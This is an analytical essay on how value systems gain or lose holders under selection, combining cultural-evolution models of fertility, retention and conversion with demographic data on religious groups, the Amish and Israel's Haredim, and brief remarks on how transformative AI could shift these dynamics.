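# Which values win under selection pressure after transformative AI

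## What does it mean for a value system to win?

A value system is a set of norms, goals and moral beliefs that people, institutions or AI systems hold and can pass on. Value systems can grow in different ways, as religion shows. Between 2010 and 2020, Muslims were the world's fastest-growing religious group and people with no religion came second, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. Muslims grew mostly through births. According to Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020*, Muslim women had about 3.1 children each in the first half of the decade. Only about one in 100 adults who grew up Muslim had left, and a similar number had joined. Religiously unaffiliated women had 1.7 children each, below the 2.1 that a group typically needs to hold its size. The unaffiliated grew through converts. For every 100 adults under 55 who grew up without a religion,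 24.2 others had joined them and 7.5 had left. Their share of the world's population rose from 23.3% to 24.2%, according to Evangelical Focus' *A world with more Muslims and ‘nones’*.

Neither label is quite a value system. Pew asks people what their religion is, if any, so a devout believer and a nominal one can give the same answer. The unaffiliated share no creed. But researchers have measured membership across many countries, so much of the evidence about values is evidence about membership.

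Advanced AI could change all the ways value systems gain and lose holders. Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and the usual assumption is that it can do nearly all the work people now do, including teaching, persuading, governing and fighting. Some arguments also depend on the existence of digital minds, meaning AI systems or software emulations of human brains that hold values, act on them and can multiply by copying. A value system could then gain holders through copying, without anyone being born or converted.

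### Selection and inheritance

Selection is a change in how common different values are, caused by some spreading or surviving better than others. The logic comes from biology. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, traces perhaps its most cited summary to Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. Lewontin gave three conditions: individuals differ (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success), and offspring resemble their parents in whatever produced the success (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will evolve. Lewontin added that the mechanism of inheritance does not matter and that it could be culture.

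Selection does not require a struggle over scarce resources. Lewontin described test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA, a molecule that an enzyme can copy. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows the copying. With the chemical present, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. If the two start in equal amounts, then after a little over eight minutes the ordinary RNA has grown fourfold and the mutant about seventeenfold, so the ordinary RNA's share of the mixture has fallen from half to less than a fifth. Without the chemical, both double every minute, so neither gains on the other.

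The mutant's advantage depended on its surroundings, and the same is true of values. AI matters here largely because it changes the surroundings in which values spread. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that once AI systems create, spread and select cultural products, they exert their own selection pressure on culture, which might favour whatever AI systems can easily understand and pass on.

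People learn values by several routes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes vertical transmission (from parents), oblique transmission (from other members of the older generation, such as teachers), and horizontal transmission (from peers). Horizontal transmission changes a culture faster than vertical transmission does. Learners also tend to copy prestigious people, or whatever most of their group does.

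All this is much messier than genetics, and some critics have concluded that culture cannot evolve in any strict sense, because ideas blend and learners make mistakes. McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, answer with a small model that Boyd and Richerson published in 1985. Each learner observes two cultural parents, with some error, and adopts the average of what they seem to do. Let V be the variance of some attitude in the population and ε the variance of the errors. After one round of learning the variance is

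V′ = ½(V + ε).

If learners copy without error (ε = 0), the variance halves every generation, and selection soon has almost no variation to act on. With errors, the variance settles at V = ε, because errors restore the differences that averaging removes. Inaccurate learning therefore does not by itself stop a culture from evolving, but selection must be stronger to have a clear effect, since copying errors can drown out weak selection.

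Dual inheritance theory adds the genes back in. It holds that people inherit both genes and culture, and that each affects the evolution of the other. In a purely genetic model, as McElreath and Henrich set it out, the change in a gene's frequency p depends on p and on the environment E:

Δp = F(p, E).

If behaviour also depends on what earlier people did, the model needs the frequency q of some cultural trait, and a second equation:

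Δp = F(p, q, E) and Δq = G(p, q, E).

Dairy farming is the standard example of a cultural invention affecting genetic evolution, because it made the genes for digesting milk in adulthood more common. The theory also allows for a child, who has only two genetic parents, to have many cultural parents with very unequal influence.

A value system can lose under natural selection, which works through births and deaths, while winning under cultural selection, which works through bias in whom and what people copy, or the reverse. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, who built the first full mathematical framework for cultural evolution in 1981, separated the two kinds of selection. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* (Billiard and Alvergne, 2017) sets out the distinction. Between 2010 and 2020, the religiously unaffiliated lost ground under natural selection but gained more ground under cultural selection.

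Lewontin later rejected the extension to culture. In 1999, he and Joseph Fracchia argued that culture has no real counterpart to reproduction or natural selection, and that the analogy leaves out the power relations that explain cultural change, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007). The philosopher Elliott Sober made the milder complaint that social scientists want to know why people adopt one idea over another, and talk of selection may only redescribe the answer. Boyd and Richerson reply that people are bad at working out what individual choices add up to across a population, which is what the models are for. That seems right, but Sober's complaint still matters, because "the fittest values win" explains nothing if the fittest values are simply the ones that won. To explain why they won, researchers have to measure the causes separately, such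 as how many children people have, how many of those children stay, and how many outsiders join.

### Three measures of winning

Winning can mean having more holders, a larger share of the population, or a larger share of wealth and power. A value system can gain on one of these measures while losing on another. Christianity gained 122 million members between 2010 and 2020, Michigan Public reported, but shrank as a share of the world's population, to nearly 29%. A missionary could consider the added members a success, but someone asking which outlook will set the majority's norms would need to look at the falling share.

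A value system's share of the population can differ greatly from its share of power. Suppose that 90 people in a village of 100 hold one set of values and own one unit of wealth each, while the other ten hold different values and own 20 units each. The ten own 200 of the village's 290 units, or 69%. In *On value drift*, the economist Robin Hanson treats what happens in any region of space and time as the result of what the actors there want, how much power each has, and what the universe permits. If he is right, the number of people who hold a value system is only a proxy for its influence.

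The number of people who hold a value system has been a tolerable proxy for its influence for as long as armies, factories and tax offices have needed large numbers of people. AI that does nearly all human work would weaken this connection, because the rich could then buy labour without raising children or persuading anyone to share their values.

A value system can also gain followers because the people who hold it are powerful. In Fiji, Henrich and Broesch found that people seen as successful at one thing, such as growing yams, were also asked for advice about other things, such as fishing. If values spread the same way, a rich minority's values can be copied until most people hold them, so the value system with the most power may at first differ from the one with the most followers and later be the same. A prediction that a value system will win is incomplete without a measure and a date.

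### Spreading, persisting and lock-in

A value system can attract many people and still lose members overall because even more people leave. The Pew Research Center found that for every 100 adults under 55 who were raised Buddhist, 12.3 others had joined, more than twice the Christian rate of 5.5. But 22.1 had left, so Buddhism had a net loss from switching. Hinduism gained and lost almost nobody this way, and with birth rates near the world average, its share of the world's population stayed level.

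The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates one model of cultural evolution with recipes. A home cook learns dozens, makes most of them once or twice, and keeps using a few for years. Another model, by Acerbi, Enquist and Ghirlanda, divides people into the "open", who keep acquiring new traits, and the "conservative", who do not. An open person can become conservative, but a conservative person cannot become open, because that would require acquiring a new trait. A trait that stops people from acquiring others therefore has an advantage that does not depend on its appeal.

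Lock-in is the extreme case of persistence. It is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain possible, which here means far fewer values among the powerful. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, thinks several events with extremely lasting effects are fairly likely within present lifetimes, including a global concentration of power and the creation of institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence. Lock-in might also happen without a seizure of power. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled how norms change in populations that use AI often, and they warn of lock-in where developers align AI systems with people's values and the alignment does not adapt afterwards. Locked-in values need not be popular, since a small ruling group could fix values that hardly anyone else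 shares.

### The senses of "drift"

Writers on this subject use "drift" to mean quite different things. In genetics it means change by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates this with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. A large sample will roughly match the urn's proportions, but a handful may not. The effect shrinks as the population grows. Suppose half of one generation holds some value, and each member of the next copies a random member of the first. The share holding that value will typically change by five percentage points in a population of 100, and by 0.05 points in a population of a million.

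Chance could still shift the values of billions of people. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman showed that the strength of cultural drift depends on how learning is organised, as well as on population size. If a billion people took their values from three AI models, accidents in how those models were made would greatly affect what those people valued.

It is also hard to distinguish chance from selection after the fact. Billiard and Alvergne describe a dispute over how pottery was decorated in western Germany between about 5300 and 4850 BC. Bentley and colleagues found that the variety of designs was consistent with potters copying one another at random. Shennan and Wilkinson applied different statistics to the same sample and saw signs that potters late in the period preferred rare designs. A later test by Kandler and Shennan also rejected pure chance. Distinguishing chance from selection is unlikely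 to be easier for moral beliefs.

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson uses "cultural drift" more broadly, to mean what happens when selection on a culture becomes weak. Some of the change is a random walk, and some is predictable because people return towards a human nature that earlier selection had moved them away from. His examples of the predictable part include more leisure and travel, less religion and fewer children.

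"Value drift" can also be a term of disapproval. In *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift*, a post on a forum for people trying to do as much good as they can, it means an inner change that removes most of the altruistic value of someone's life. In *Is value drift net positive, net negative, or neither*, a student on the same forum reports finding definitions that range from any change in values to a loss of altruistic motivation. LessWrong's *Value drift* extends the term to AI systems whose goals change, often in ways that nobody intended.

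Value drift here means change in values that neither selection nor anyone's considered choice directs. It includes both chance changes and Hanson's predictable slide, and it may be for better or worse. It excludes a person changing their mind after careful thought, and a society's values being replaced by others that people were readier to copy. Falling birth rates show that selection and drift can be hard to separate. If people have small families because they imitate the successful, that is cultural selection, even though it lowers the birth rate, but if what counts as success has itself changed without selection or considered choice directing it, that part is drift.

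### Winning is not being right

A value can win under any of these definitions without being true or good. Early theories of cultural evolution fell from favour partly because people took evolution to mean inevitable progress through fixed stages, a reading the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls mistaken.

A trait can win under selection without being good for the organism that carries it. Lewontin gives an example from the fungus *Aspergillus*, in which a mutant particle inside the cell multiplies at the expense of the normal kind. A fungus left with only the mutant kind dies, so the particle wins within the cell but loses among fungi. Similarly, a norm can spread easily from person to person while ruining the groups that adopt it.

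Hanson offers the best reason to still care about winning. He writes in *Our Big Oops* that lineages that fail to adapt "go away", so anyone who hopes to achieve something through their descendants needs those descendants to exist. This argument treats survival as a means, and a community that survives by giving up the values it hoped to carry forward has not achieved what it wanted.

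## How do fertility, retention and conversion combine?

A group's birth rate is a poor guide to its future unless we also know how many of the children stay. If enough of them leave, large families can end up adding members to a rival group. A model with two groups and made-up numbers is the simplest way to show this.

### Two groups and a one-way exit

Suppose women in one group have five children each and women in another have 1.6. Every child has two parents, so the children number a = 2.5 times their parents' generation in the high-fertility group and b = 0.8 times in the low-fertility group. Let r be retention, the share of the high-fertility group's children who still belong to it as adults. The rest join the low-fertility group and have as many children as its other members. Assume that nobody moves the other way and that every child survives to adulthood.

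If the groups have H and L adults now, the next generation has

H′ = raH

L′ = bL + (1 − r)aH.

The high-fertility group grows in number if ra exceeds 1, which here means retention above 0.4. While the group is tiny, its leavers hardly affect its neighbours' numbers, which multiply by b each generation. The group therefore gains share of the population if ra exceeds b, which here means retention above 0.32. With retention of 0.35, the group shrinks by an eighth each generation but still gains share, because its neighbours shrink by a fifth.

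The gains do not continue to 100%, because a bigger group also produces more leavers. Let p be the high-fertility group's share. For each adult alive now, the two groups together raise ap + b(1 − p) children, of whom rap stay in the high-fertility group. The new share is therefore

p′ = rap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

It stops changing when p′ = p, which gives a long-run share of

p* = (ra − b) / (a − b).

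| Retention (r) | Growth of a small group per generation (ra) | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.38 | 93% |
| 0.85 | 2.13 | 78% |
| 0.60 | 1.50 | 41% |
| 0.35 | 0.88 | 4% |
| below 0.32 | below 0.80 | 0% |

Lowering the group's retention rate from 0.95 to 0.85 lowers its long-run share of the population by 15 percentage points, even if its birth rate stays the same. With retention below 0.66, the group never becomes a majority.

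Once the share has settled, both groups grow at the same rate, ra. Members of the low-fertility group do not have enough children to replace themselves, so its growth depends on people who leave the high-fertility group. At retention of 0.85, about 62% of the adults in the low-fertility group grew up in the high-fertility group. Someone who tracked only the size of this secular population might conclude that it sustains itself.

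The growth is slow at first. A group that starts at 0.1% of the population with retention of 0.85 is still under 5% after four generations. It reaches 11%, 24%, 42% and 59% in the next four, so it becomes a majority between the seventh and eighth generations, or after about two centuries. Starting at 1% brings the majority forward by only a little over two generations. Retention of 0.85 is roughly the Amish rate, if a comment on *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* is right that 10–15% have left in recent years.

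The calculation's biggest weakness is that it holds a, b and r fixed for all that time. It also assumes that leavers immediately switch to having small families. If they kept some of their parents' habits, the low-fertility group would grow faster and the high-fertility group would settle at a lower share.

### Adding converts

Suppose that 1% of children raised in the low-fertility group join the high-fertility group as adults and adopt its family size. With retention of 0.85, the high-fertility group's long-run share stays at 78%, because by then few outsiders remain to convert. But the group reaches a majority two generations sooner, between the fifth and sixth generations. Conversion matters more when retention is low. With retention of 0.3, the group would vanish without converts, but with them its share settles at about 5%.

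A fixed rate flatters small groups, though. When the group is 0.1% of the population, 1% of everyone else's children amounts to eight converts for each existing member. It is more natural to assume that members do the recruiting. Let each member bring in k converts per generation when almost everyone is an outsider, and proportionally fewer as outsiders run out. The small group now gains share if ra + k exceeds b, and its long-run share becomes

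p* = (ra + k − b) / (a − b + k).

At retention of 0.85, recruiting three converts for every ten members (k = 0.3) raises the group's long-run share of the population from 78% to 81% and makes it a majority about one generation sooner. For a small group, recruiting at this rate has the same effect as raising retention by 12 percentage points. At retention of 0.3, it keeps the group from dying out, and the group's long-run share is 12.5%.

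A group can never disappear if outsiders join at a fixed rate whatever its size, but if recruitment depends on existing members, a group with poor retention and few recruits still dies out.

Real populations also have deaths, migration and adults who change their minds. *Evolutionary Decomposition and the Mechanisms of Cultural Change* (Beheim and Baldini, 2012) gives an equation that splits any change in a trait's frequency exactly into six parts: the number of children its holders have, differences between those children and their parents, deaths, immigration, changes within individuals, and emigration. In the paper's small example, the share of people with a trait falls from 60% to 37.5% between two censuses. Holders of the trait had more children and died less often, so a researcher who looked only at births and deaths would have expected it to spread. It declined because some children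 differed from their parents and some adults dropped the trait.

Beheim and Baldini also simulated about 1,000 settlers on an island, a fifth of whom held an invented creed called Snoobism that favours large families and healthy living. Snoobs had more children and lived longer, yet for a century their share stayed at 20–25%, because many more people abandoned the creed than adopted it. Then those losses shrank, more people began to join than leave, and by the end of the 270-year simulation nearly everyone was a Snoob. A belief's share can therefore stay steady because equally large losses from conversion cancel a large birth advantage. If those losses stop, the share may grow suddenly. The method needs repeated censuses that track individuals and their parents, and few real datasets about beliefs do this.

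### What leavers take with them

In the two-group model, the share of the low-fertility group with no ancestor in the high-fertility group keeps falling towards zero. Robert Rowthorn, an economist at Cambridge, built a dual inheritance model in *Religion, fertility and genes* (2011) to study how this sort of movement between groups affects a population's genes.

Each person in the model is either religious or secular and carries one of two variants of a "religiosity gene", which stands in for the many genes that might incline someone towards religion. Religious and secular people don't marry each other. Religious couples have more children whichever variant they carry, because family size comes from their culture. Children inherit a variant from their parents and start out with their parents' outlook, but some later switch. Carriers of the religiosity variant are less likely to leave religion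 and more likely to take it up.

Rowthorn found that the religiosity variant eventually spreads to nearly everyone, as long as religious people go on having more children. The number of people who leave the religion affects how far below 100% the religious share of the population settles, but not whether the variant spreads. PhysOrg's *Model predicts 'religiosity gene' will dominate society* (2011) reports his explanation that when many people leave, they carry the variant into the secular population and pass it on to their descendants there.

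The gene raises fertility only indirectly: its carriers are more often religious and so have more children on average. The World Values Survey, which Rowthorn used, found an average of 2.5 children among adults who attended services more than once a week and 1.67 among those who never went. Suppose that religious and non-religious people have families of these sizes, and that half of carriers are religious, against 40% of everyone else. Carriers then average 2.09 children and the others 2.00, so the ratio of carriers to others grows by about 4% per generation and takes about 17 generations to double. A gene with a weak effect on religiosity still wins in the model, but very slowly. With a much wider fertility gap, as between strict sects and the secular population, Rowthorn's simulations show a sizeable genetic change within a few generations.

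The disposition that spreads may have little to do with God. Earlier research linked a genetic leaning towards religion with conservatism, obedience to authority and a liking for ritual. Rowthorn admits he can only speculate about how such a leaning would appear in secular people. If he is right, a religion could change the temperament of the wider society even if most of its children left to join it, and membership figures would not show the change.

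The single gene is a deliberate simplification. Varsity's *Evolving towards God?* reports that studies attribute about 40% of a person's inclination to believe in God to genes, and that researchers generally presume many genes are involved. The switching rates are also constant, so people in the model are no more likely to become secular when surrounded by secular people. The assumption that nobody marries out is perhaps the least realistic, and later work shows that the results depend a good deal on it.

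### When some people marry out

*Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating* (Creanza, Fogarty and Feldman, 2012) presents a more general model that can approximate Rowthorn's. In niche construction, organisms change their surroundings and so change the selection acting on them, as beavers do by building dams. In cultural niche construction, the surroundings are social. For instance, beliefs about marriage can affect which other beliefs parents pass on.

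The model follows two traits, each of which can be cultural or genetic. The first affects how many children a person has. The second determines how large that effect is and how strongly people prefer a partner who matches them on the first trait. Other parameters set the chance that each kind of couple passes on each trait.

Creanza and colleagues restated Rowthorn's case by treating religious belief as the trait that raises fertility and the genetic predisposition as the other trait, and by ruling out mixed marriages. If belief raises the fertility of predisposed people more than that of others, the predisposition spreads to everyone while belief and unbelief both persist. Rowthorn reached the same result with a gene that makes people likelier to be religious. In this version, the gene does not affect the chance of switching but gives its carriers a larger fertility advantage when they are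 religious, so the result does not require a gene for believing. If belief raises everyone's fertility equally, however, the gene has no advantage in this version, and its final frequency depends on its starting frequency.

Next they allowed mixed marriages. In surveys they cite, between 62% and 91% of people in various religious groups had married within their group. With in-group marriage roughly in that range, several outcomes were possible. In one run, belief raised fertility by 12% for people with the predisposition and by 11% for people without it. All four kinds of people persisted, with the predisposition present in about 82% of the population and belief in 65%. When they set both fertility gains at 12%, the predisposition disappeared for almost every starting point.

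A single percentage point of fertility therefore determined whether the gene survived. Marriage patterns appear to be the reason. In both runs, people without the predisposition were much more likely to insist on a partner who shared their outlook. The children of mixed couples became believers only about 30% of the time, so the predisposed lost part of their fertility advantage when they married out. Nothing suggests that real people without religious leanings are more selective about partners, and the runs are best read as showing what is possible. Even so, they undermine the claim that higher religious fertility must spread a religiosity gene to everyone.

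Creanza and colleagues also leave out contact. In their model, children differ from their parents at constant rates, no matter how common each belief is. The model passes on the two traits independently, so it cannot reproduce Rowthorn's switching rates exactly.

### When society does the teaching

In all these models, the chance that a child stays is fixed or depends on the child's own genes and parents. But a child of the only devout family in a town faces different influences from a child in a devout town. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman represented this in a simple way.

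Bisin and Verdier (2008), in *Cultural Transmission*, restate the baseline version. Each family has one parent and one child. The child adopts the parent's trait with probability d. If that fails, the child copies a person picked at random from the whole population. When a fraction q of the population has the parent's trait, the chance that the child ends up with it is

r = d + (1 − d)q.

Suppose all parents pass on their values to 60% of their children, and the other 40% copy a random member of the population. A minority that makes up 5% of the population then keeps 62% of its children, and the majority keeps 98%, because most of the people a child might copy hold the majority's values. A group may therefore have a low retention rate only because it is small.

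If the groups' parents succeed at rates d₁ and d₂, the first group's share changes at the rate

dq/dt = (d₁ − d₂)q(1 − q).

The group whose parents teach more successfully takes over completely, however small it was at first. If parents in both groups are equally successful, each group's share stays the same, because the minority loses a larger fraction of its children but the majority has enough more children that both lose the same number.

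This baseline gives every parent one child. Putting the earlier birth rates back in, with a for the first group and b for the second, makes the change in the first group's share over one generation

Δq = q(1 − q)(ad₁ − bd₂) / (aq + b(1 − q)).

Which group wins now depends only on the number of children per parent multiplied by the share who keep their parents' values. If high-fertility parents have a = 2.5 children each and pass on their values to 30% of them, they outcompete low-fertility parents who have b = 0.8 children each and pass on their values to 90%, since 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the high-fertility parents' rate falls to 25%, their group loses and dies out, despite having about three times as many children per parent.

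This version never leaves a lasting minority, whereas the two-group model nearly always did. In the two-group model, children leave at a fixed rate, so a devout majority keeps producing secular adults indefinitely. Here, children leave because of the people around them, so departures fall toward zero as the secular population shrinks. Forecasts of a permanent secular minority therefore depend on whether people would still leave a religion when almost everyone they know belongs to it.

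The baseline's prediction of complete takeover is also its main problem, because Basques, Catalans, Quebecois and Orthodox Jews have kept their cultures for generations while surrounded by much larger ones. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman could soften the prediction by adding migration, copying among peers and random changes in what people believe. Boyd and Richerson let d depend on how common a trait is. None of them explained d as something parents choose.

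### Parents who respond to their surroundings

In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, Bisin and Verdier (2001) treat d as something parents choose. Parents in their model love their children but judge the children's lives by their own standards, which Bisin and Verdier call imperfect empathy. A devout mother may know that her son is content as an atheist and still count his atheism as a loss. Let ΔV be how much better it is, in a parent's eyes, to have a child who shares the parent's trait. Teaching takes time and money, and parents weigh these against ΔV.

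Their effort makes a difference only if society would otherwise have taught the child something else, which happens with probability 1 − q. The value of a little more success at home is therefore (1 − q)ΔV. Take d²/2 as the cost of achieving a success rate of d, on a scale where ΔV is at most 1. Parents then choose

d = (1 − q)ΔV.

If ΔV is 0.8 for everyone, parents in a 5% minority succeed in teaching their children 76% of the time, while parents in the majority try only hard enough to succeed 4% of the time. The minority now keeps 77% of its children, up from 62% when everyone taught equally well, and the majority keeps 95%. The minority still grows, because the majority is so much larger that the 5% of children it loses outnumber the 23% the minority loses.

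Bisin and Verdier proved a general version of this. Home and society are cultural substitutes if parents teach less as their trait becomes more common, and stop entirely once everyone has it. If that holds for both groups, the population moves towards the same mixture from any mixed starting point and stays there. Neither trait can disappear, because parents teach more as their trait becomes rarer. If parents instead teach more as their trait becomes more common, home and society are complements. The population then ends up uniform, and which trait wins depends on the initial shares.

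Bisin and Verdier found that the result still holds when groups differ in fertility, whether birth rates are fixed or parents choose them. With the simple cost function above, equal ΔV and the birth rates from the worked example, the high-fertility group's share settles at a/(a + b), or about 76%. Here the low-fertility group survives without a permanent supply of leavers, because its parents teach harder as it shrinks. But fertility choices on their own push the population towards uniformity, because parents in a majority can expect their children to turn out as they wish, which makes having more children attractive.

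Minorities can also preserve their traits through marriage. In the model of Bisin and Verdier (2000), *Beyond the Melting Pot*, only parents who share a trait can teach it directly, so people who care about passing it on look for a partner who has it. Members of a minority have to make an effort to find one, since a random partner would probably be an outsider. French aristocrats organise chains of dancing parties for families in their own directory, and matchmakers in the Orthodox Jewish neighbourhood of Boro Park, in New York, tell each side how observant the other is. In an American survey from 1987–88, 51% of marriages were between people of the same religion, compared with 37% of cohabiting couples, which is some evidence that people choose spouses with children in mind.

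In the 1960s some scholars predicted that Orthodox Jews in the United States would assimilate. Bisin and Verdier argue that such forecasts failed because they assumed current trends would continue, when members of a shrinking minority can be expected to take more care over whom they marry and what they teach their children. The same argument counts against projecting any fixed retention rate over two centuries, including the 0.85 in the worked example. Parents in a growing sect might become less careful, while secular parents might start to worry about what their children believe if the secular population shrinks.

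The evidence that parents behave like this is mixed. Bisin, Topa and Verdier (2004), in *Religious Intermarriage and Socialization in the United States*, fitted the model to survey data from 1972 to 1996. The observed marriages and upbringings were consistent with Protestants, Catholics and Jews all strongly preferring children of their own faith and making sacrifices to get them. This supports the motive in the model, but it is a weaker test than an independent estimate would be, because the researchers used the model to estimate the motive. Cohen-Zada found that Americans' demand for private religious schooling falls as the religious minority's share of the population rises, as substitution predicts. Patacchini and Zenou found the opposite pattern in British education, where family and surroundings reinforce each other. Substitution may therefore hold for religion but not for other things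 parents want to pass on.

Even where substitution holds, it may not be enough to preserve diversity. Hiller, Wu and Zhang (2023), in *Marital Preferences and Stable Matching in Cultural Evolution*, show that once people's preferences about partners vary, substitution is neither sufficient nor necessary for diversity to last. Diversity can also survive without any effort by parents. In *A model for the evolutionary diversification of religions* (2008), religions spread from person to person, and several coexist because each loses believers faster as it grows. The paper's theory is that large religious societies come to oppress their lower classes.

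The simple cost function used above implies that two groups with equal fertility that care equally about passing on their traits should each end up with half the population. For a minority to stay at 5%, its members would have to care one-nineteenth as much as the majority does, which is hard to believe of Orthodox Jews or Basques. Either such minorities are still growing towards a much larger share, or something else holds them back. One possible obstacle is that a trait can limit a person's economic opportunities. Bisin and Verdier exclude this from the basic model by restricting it to "pure" traits, which have no such effect, and they name language as an exception. Parents who think the majority's ways will help their child find work may teach their own ways less firmly, even if they would prefer them to continue.

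The models also simplify society by assuming that children whose parents fail to pass on their values copy someone at random, so each value system's influence outside the home matches its share of the population. Schools, broadcasters and states have never been that neutral, and AI tutors need not be either. A group that controls what children learn outside the home could win over far more of them than its size would predict, and minority parents would then have to work harder to keep the same share of their children in the group.

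## Which groups are growing now, and is it by births or by conversion?

Muslims grow through births and the religiously unaffiliated through converts. Christians have fairly large families, but many people raised Christian leave the religion. The best evidence comes from Pew Research Center, which combined surveys from 117 countries and territories that held 92% of the world's population in 2010. The surveys asked adults about their childhood religion and their present one. Pew counted only people aged 18 to 54 to focus on recent decades.

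This method misses some movement. It does not count a Catholic who becomes a Protestant as having switched, because both are Christian. The researchers had no data for another 84 countries and territories, and assumed that nobody there switched. The survey they used for China had no question about respondents' own childhood religion, so they used the mother's religion when the respondent was 14.

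We can roughly estimate the size of a group's next generation by multiplying its number of children per parent by the net effect of switching. As in the two-group model, the number of children per parent is roughly half the fertility rate. Christian women had 2.7 children each in 2010–15, or 1.35 per parent. For every 100 people raised Christian, 17.1 had left and 5.5 others had joined, which leaves 88.4. The next generation of Christians should therefore be 1.35 × 0.884 = 1.19 times the size of this one. The table gives the same estimate for other groups, using retention rates from Pew Research Center's *Globally, 1 in 10 adults under 55 have left their childhood religion*.

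| Group | Children per woman, 2010–15 | Retention | Net switching per 100 raised | Next generation relative to this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 3.1 | 99% | about 0 | 1.55 |
| Christians | 2.7 | 83% | −11.6 | 1.19 |
| Unaffiliated | 1.7 | 93% | +16.7 | 0.99 |
| Buddhists | 1.6 | 78% | −9.8 | 0.72 |

On these figures, Christians still have an advantage over the unaffiliated in births, even after switching. But between 2010 and 2020, the Christian share of the world's population fell by 1.8 percentage points while the unaffiliated share rose by 0.9.

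### Why the unaffiliated grew anyway

The estimate is about right for Christians. Growth of 19% over a 30-year generation is about 6% a decade, and Christianity grew by about 6% between 2010 and 2020, gaining 122 million members. Its share of the world's population fell because that population grew by about 12%. If nobody switched religion, the same calculation would give Christian growth of about 10% a decade, so people leaving Christianity explain most of its lost share, as Pew Research Center concluded.

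The estimate implies almost no growth for the unaffiliated, but their numbers rose by about 17%. One reason is that a population can keep growing long after its fertility falls below replacement, because the large generations born earlier are still alive and having children. China's fertility fell below replacement in the early 1990s, and its population did not begin to shrink for another three decades. The unaffiliated also tend to live in countries with higher life expectancy, which averaged 76 years in 2010 against 70 worldwide. These effects are temporary, since only 19% of the unaffiliated were under 15 in 2010, compared with 35% of Muslims.

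The switching rates also cover several decades, and the surveys cannot isolate the years from 2010 to 2020. If people left religion faster in that decade than before, the rates in the table are too low for that decade. The rates also omit Christianity's loss of children whose Christian parents raised them without religion. The surveys count these children as raised unaffiliated, so they don't appear as people who left Christianity. Researchers have little cross-national data on how often this happens.

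Geography matters too, because Christians have most of their children in places where few people leave the religion. In countries that score high on the United Nations' index of human development, which combines life expectancy, education and income, a median of 18% of adults under 55 had switched religion. In countries with low scores, the median was 3%. Suppose half of all Christians live where women have 3.8 children and net switching removes 3%, and the other half live where women have 1.6 children and net switching removes 20%. The averages across the two halves are close to the real ones, but the first half grows by 84% in a generation and the second shrinks by 36%. Overall growth is 24%, a little more than the averages suggest. Regional differences therefore explain how Christianity can shrink quickly in rich countries while its world membership rises, but they do not explain the fall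 in the Christian share of the world's population.

Within a region, migration can matter as much as births or conversion. Europe's Muslim population grew by 6.2 million over the decade, and an estimated 3.5 million of that increase were people born outside Europe.

### The Amish

The Amish, a strict Christian group in North America, grow almost entirely through births. They numbered about 421,200 in June 2026, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of children stay Amish. Using records covering roughly 90% of the Amish, Penn State demographer Cory Anderson found an average of 6.1 children per woman (7.2 per married woman), compared with about 1.5 for American women overall. He found only 154 people who had joined the Amish in the past 70 or 80 years.

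The Amish population doubles about every 20 years, according to Elizabethtown College, but the college's own recent figures imply slower growth. The population rose from 318,390 in 2017 to 421,200 in 2026, or about 3.2% a year. At that rate, the doubling time is

9 × ln 2 / ln(421,200 / 318,390) ≈ 22 years.

In the last of those years, the Amish population grew by only about 10,245, or 2.5%, a rate that would double it in 28 years. One year is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the researchers compile their estimates from almanacs, newspaper correspondents and settlement directories. The number of congregations rose by 5.5% that same year, compared with an average of 3.7% a year since 2017. Either congregations are getting smaller or the latest population estimate is too low, so 22 years is probably the safest estimate of the doubling time.

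Births and retention are enough to explain this growth. Women have 6.1 children on average and 85% of those children stay in the group, so each generation is about 2.6 times as large as the one before. A population growing by 3.2% a year takes about 31 years to grow that much, which is a plausible gap between generations when women marry at about 21 and have six or seven children.

### Israel's Haredim

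Israel's Haredim, or strictly Orthodox Jews, resemble the Amish in their birth rate and retention, but their families are getting smaller. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky 2026) puts Haredi fertility at 6.2 children per woman in 2023, down from a peak of 7.3 in 2003. Other Jewish women in Israel had 2.3 children on average. Regev and Miletzky count 1.31 million Haredim, 12.9% of Israel's population, and estimate growth at 3.45% a year after allowing for people who leave and join. At that rate, the Haredi population would double in about 20 years.

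*Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) gives higher figures of 6.5 children per woman in 2021–23, a population of 1.45 million, and growth of 4.2% a year, which would double the population in about 17 years. Nobody keeps a definitive list of who is Haredi, so Regev and Miletzky infer it from government records, including where people live and which schools they attended. They argue that their totals are lower because this method is more precise.

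Haredi fertility also varies widely. Women in Hasidic communities, each led by a rabbi known as a rebbe, average seven children. Those in the Sephardic stream, whose families came from North Africa and the Middle East, average 5.3, down from 6.9 in 2003. Haredi women in Tel Aviv average 3.4.

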